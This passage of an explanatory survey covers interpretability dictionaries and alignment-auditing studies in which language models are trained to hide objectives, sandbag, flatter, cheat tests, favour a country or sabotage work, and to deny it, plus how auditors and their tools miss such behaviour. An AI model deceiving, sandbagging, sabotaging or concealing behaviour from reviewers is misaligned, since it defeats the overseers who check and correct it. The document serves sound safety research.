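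Tests on real models cover selected concepts, such as the boroughs or the letters of the alphabet. Board games are another option, because the state of the board supplies a list of known features. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used pictures in which people had already marked attributes such as a bird's belly pattern. For each attribute, the method picks the feature that best matches the marked images, sets aside the images that feature covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. The method can therefore count a concept as found even if the dictionary has split it among several features.

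Klotz and colleagues then changed one attribute at a time, such as replacing a plain belly with a striped one, and checked whether the matched features responded. Larger dictionaries matched the marked attributes better, but their features often responded less reliably to the changes. Medium-sized dictionaries gave the best balance between the two.

### Larger dictionaries and pooled ones

The simplest remedy is a larger dictionary, which did help with the boroughs and other named concepts. But some of the extra features only divide concepts that already had a feature. Anthropic's dictionary of 1 million features had one for San Francisco, and its dictionary of 34 million had eleven. Larger dictionaries also have more absorption and overlap less with one another.

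Pooling several dictionaries makes use of their differences. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) tested two ways to pool them on three language models. One averages the output of autoencoders trained from different random starts. The other trains each new autoencoder on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, which should produce fewer duplicate features. Pooled dictionaries reconstructed the models' activity better than a single dictionary with the same total number of features, and were also better at detecting concepts.

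Nine dictionaries of 32,768 features each would take about two person-years to read, compared with 11 weeks for one, and a tenth dictionary would probably still add new features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their pool and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and was more reproducible. But selecting features this way could make a safety review worse, because the discarded features tend to be rare ones.

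A reproducible search can still be incomplete, because it may miss the same concepts every time. In the GPT-2 tests, an older design that relies on the sparsity penalty had fewer than 1% unstable features, but it reconstructed less of the activity.

### Training on targeted text

Dictionaries favour common concepts, so researchers can change the training text to make a rare subject common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with about 9,000 tokens of physics writing and retrieved 13.9 million similar tokens from a general web collection. They then trained an existing dictionary further on these tokens, after which its features promoted more of the rare words in physics papers.

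Further training can also make the dictionary worse at what it already covers. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), retraining a whole dictionary on United Nations debates lowered the variance it explained on general text from 72% to 52%. The researchers propose leaving the first dictionary unchanged and training a second one, with 1,024 features, on the first one's errors. On chemistry text, this raised the variance explained in a Qwen model from 57% to 72%, with almost no change on general text.

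An expert could read the 1,024 new features in about 14 hours, so this is the most practical of the remedies when a review has a definite subject. However, Koriagin and colleagues measured reconstruction, and the artificial tests show that reconstruction can reveal little about which concepts are missing. Someone must also choose the subject in advance.

### Doing without a list

A reviewer who already knows what to look for may not need a dictionary. Chanin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on labelled words to recognize first letters directly from the model's activity. The probe did better than the best single features in every Gemma dictionary they compared it with. Probes have no absorption problem, but they need labelled examples for each concept.

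Other methods describe the model's activity in words. Barez and colleagues discuss two of them. Patchscopes uses the language model itself to explain its activity, and LatentQA fine-tunes a model to do so. Neither has to choose from a fixed set of features, so a concept could appear in an answer even if no dictionary had an entry for it. But the reviewer has to decide which activity to examine and what to ask about it. A dictionary can show people features they would not have thought to look for, as OpenAI's researchers found with sarcasm.

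## Planted behaviours as a test of what model reviews miss

If reviewers find nothing alarming in a model, either the model is harmless or they missed something. To measure how often reviewers miss problems, researchers need models whose problems are already known. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give it to reviewers who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the reviewers find it. This is the closest counterpart to planting transits in Kepler's data to measure how many planets its software missed.

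### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic ran a test of this kind, called an auditing game. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to write whatever would score well with a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The teams had several techniques available, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful teams identified the objective by inspecting active sparse autoencoder features.

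Three successes out of four is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and all four teams were looking for the same objective in the same model. More results are difficult to collect because people can't play the game again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are hard to recruit.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gets around this by having language-model agents play instead. An agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early guess and stopped considering others. Running many agents in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the rate to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one correct answer 75% of the time, but the combining agent still has to recognize it among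 the wrong ones. Both rates may overstate how well the agents would do on unfamiliar models, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

Interpretability tools and searches of the training data helped most in this game. Another Anthropic agent, which looks for problems by holding hundreds of conversations with a model, found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person had to read.

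Auditors did less well in a harder game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A single team of auditors tried to identify these models but could not do so by querying alone. The researchers later tried sparse autoencoders, which looked promising, but by then they knew which models were underperforming. The game could not produce a detection rate because it had only one team and could not be repeated.

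### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench*, released in early 2026, to measure such rates. They chose 14 behaviours and trained four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have each one, making 56 models in total. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

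The four versions combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations that showed it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour. The weaker form of this training used only examples of good concealment. The stronger form also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

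Without the second step, the models revealed their planted behaviours too easily. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents in response to about 51%. The stronger concealment training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%, and the models still showed the behaviours.

The reviewer was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under review, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it listed up to ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. There were 13 set-ups and 16 attempts per model, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

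### Why querying the model worked best

Three of the tools get the model to write something other than an ordinary reply. They have it continue a plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer that the agent has started. Each tool comes in a basic version and an assisted version, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
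|---|---|
| Text continuation, assisted | 58.0% |
| User's next message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Started answer, assisted | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Basic versions of the same three tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. The basic versions were no better than chat alone, so the gain came from the helper model. One reason is that the agent made little use of its tools. It never tried basic text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

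The five interpretability tools were honesty steering, another form of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which reads off the words a model's middle layers favour) and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity). How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model under review. The table shows the average difference the tools made compared with chat alone.

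| Behaviour planted with | Concealment training | Effect of interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | About zero |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

A tool can lower the agent's success rate by taking up its attention. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When the agent had Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them.

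The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The tool itself was also limited, because it recorded features on 50 general prompts, which may not activate a behaviour that needs a special context. Its dictionary was made before the behaviours were planted, so it may have lacked features for some of them.

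The best case for sparse autoencoders was a model with a planted scepticism of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two assisted query tools. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one.

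The assisted query tools also have a weakness, which is that their success can depend on how a model was trained. Text continuation succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. It probably works so well on the document-trained models because they learned their behaviour from plain text. On the hardest group, trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

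The results show what a small model could do with these tools. A stronger agent might use every tool more effectively, and the ranking could change with better follow-up questions.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Every *AuditBench* model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. A successful run may also include nine wrong guesses. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because an auditor that flagged every model as dangerous would detect all the dangerous ones.

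Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured both in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a malicious customer can remove a model's safeguards this way, even with training examples that each look harmless. The researchers had an agent audit eight models fine-tuned maliciously and five fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, 20 times each. The agent could read the training data and query the model before and after fine-tuning, but it had no interpretability tools. It gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10.

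At a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 56.2% of the 160 audits of malicious models and 1% of the 100 audits of ordinary ones. The next table shows how detection changes with the number of false alarms allowed.

| What the agent could do | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
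| Both, with ten audits combined | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Use every tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent with every tool has the highest detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it loses nearly all of that detection if no false alarms are allowed. Combining ten audits gives almost the same detection rate without any false alarms. The 1% figure is uncertain because it comes from a single audit out of 100. Even if the audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and they covered only five ordinary models. Some high scores for ordinary models were also partly justified. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

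As with Kepler's planet candidates, flags are less reliable when real cases are rare. With 56.2% detection and 1% false alarms, a flag is correct 86% of the time if one model in ten is malicious, 36% if one in 100 is, and 5% if one in 1,000 is. A company with many honest customers would therefore need a second check before acting on a flag.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller test with harmless controls. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work for Anthropic and included two versions without this training. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, using the same settings as Anthropic's audits of new models. A researcher who normally helps with those audits had two hours to judge the five models, and he classified all of them correctly. He put the probability that a model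 was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both harmless models.

The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged nearly all the individual transcripts that showed sabotage, but it then averaged over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, and this obscured the evidence. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading the most extreme cases can therefore reveal rare behaviour that an average hides. But these saboteurs made no effort to hide, and a model that made its sabotage look like honest mistakes would leave fewer revealing transcripts.

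### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose a review found all 14 of *AuditBench*'s behaviours. That would not establish that its missed rate is zero. If a review misses a share m of behaviours, and each one is an independent test, the chance that it finds all n planted behaviours is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of m at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

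For n = 14, this gives 19.3%. A review that misses nearly one behaviour in five would still get a perfect score once in 20 tries.

| Planted behaviours, all found | Upper limit on the missed rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to the three saboteurs. By the same calculation, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% even though both harmless models were cleared. When a review misses some behaviours, the upper limit on its miss rate is higher than if it had caught them all. Anthropic's agent missed three of ten, so its true miss rate could be as high as 61%.

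The models and runs are not all separate tests, because four models with the same behaviour test only one behaviour, and repeated runs on one model reveal even less about other behaviours. If each did count separately, finding the behaviour in all 56 models would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 5%, and success in all 896 runs with one tool would put it at 0.3%. With chat alone, the agent found concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64. More runs would measure these two rates more precisely, but they wouldn't show how well the agent finds a behaviour that nobody planted.

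The limit also assumes that the planted behaviours are a random sample of the ones that matter. Researchers chose the 14 by hand, and there is no list of all possible hidden behaviours to sample from. The 19% therefore applies only to behaviours like those planted, in models trained the same way.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Unwanted behaviours normally come out of long training on varied data rather than deliberate training on thousands of examples of the behaviour, so they may leave different traces from planted ones. If planted behaviours are easier to find, tests that use them will make reviews look more complete than they are.

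Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They planted each one in small models with about a billion parameters, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They also taught the behaviour to fresh models of a different design by training them on the answers of a model that already had it.

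The researchers then applied four interpretability methods. The table shows how often another language model could work out the behaviour from an activation oracle's answers when the prompts were unrelated to that behaviour.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Direct training, as part of the model's ordinary preference training | 10.8% |
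| Copied from another model, average | 16.3% |
| Copied from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Copied from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

In preference training, a model learns to favour one of two answers. The second row comes closest to how a behaviour might arise in practice, because the researchers changed part of the model's original training data instead of adding separate training at the end. A test with directly trained models would give a missed rate of 59%, and a test with copies would give 84%, even though the behaviours are equally visible in the models' answers. The planted transits in Planet Hunters were likewise easier to find than some of the real candidates.

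The copies may be harder to read because they learned from another model's normal answers. Documents and conversations written to plant a behaviour have an unnatural style, which a method may partly be detecting. But there was no simple rule for making a behaviour harder to find. Diluting the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. The order of the training data hardly mattered, at least for the cake models.

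These were very small models with trivial behaviours, so the percentages may not hold for large ones. Sparse autoencoders gave too little usable signal for the main comparison. Most of the methods worked best when they could compare a model with its earlier version, which outside reviewers often don't have. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a review method on models that were trained in many different ways but show the behaviour equally strongly. *AuditBench* varies the training but doesn't match how strongly the models show the behaviour.

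Researchers could also try to make planted behaviours more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) proposes several measures of realism for models with planted behaviours and finds that they correlate with how easy the models are to audit. It recommends preference training, then averaging the trained model's weights with those of the original. The measures only approximate realism, so a developer could optimize for them without making the behaviour more natural.

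### Testing on behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) uses no planted behaviours. Its system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 answers. CHIVE traced the mistake to the parameter names. When it renamed them a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

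Each experiment of this kind shows whether an edit changes the behaviour, so it provides a question with a known answer. The researchers counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the results of 1,294 edits, first from the transcript alone and then with an interpretability tool added.

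The table shows the chance that Opus gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The last tool, a natural-language autoencoder, turns a model's activity into a free-text description.

| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |

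None of the tools helped. The result was the same for a second model under study, with GPT-5.5 making the predictions, and with more tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the tools, and its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

Opus did use the tools' output, but the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on those that had an effect. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. It had predicted correctly from the transcript alone.

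Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tool had worked on planted behaviours because a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. For example, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, a reviewer can look for active concepts that nobody has mentioned. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the prompt, and the reviewer needed to know that it led to the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's output made that link explicit for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect.

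The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks differed as well as the behaviours. Reviewers in an auditing game have to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas Opus already knew the behaviour and a possible cause. The study therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers miss a behaviour, and the tools might still help people notice behaviours they weren't looking for. The study also excluded tools that change a model's activity, because using them could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

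CHIVE's findings could still serve as the answer key for a test of discovery. Reviewers would receive the model and a large set of prompts, and researchers would count how many of the known natural behaviours they reported. At about $1.90 per investigation, using CHIVE to find the 299 behaviours needed for a 1% limit could cost under $600. The key would omit behaviours that CHIVE can't find, including any that appear in fewer than 30% of a model's answers to a prompt, such as sabotaging the user's work one time in a hundred.
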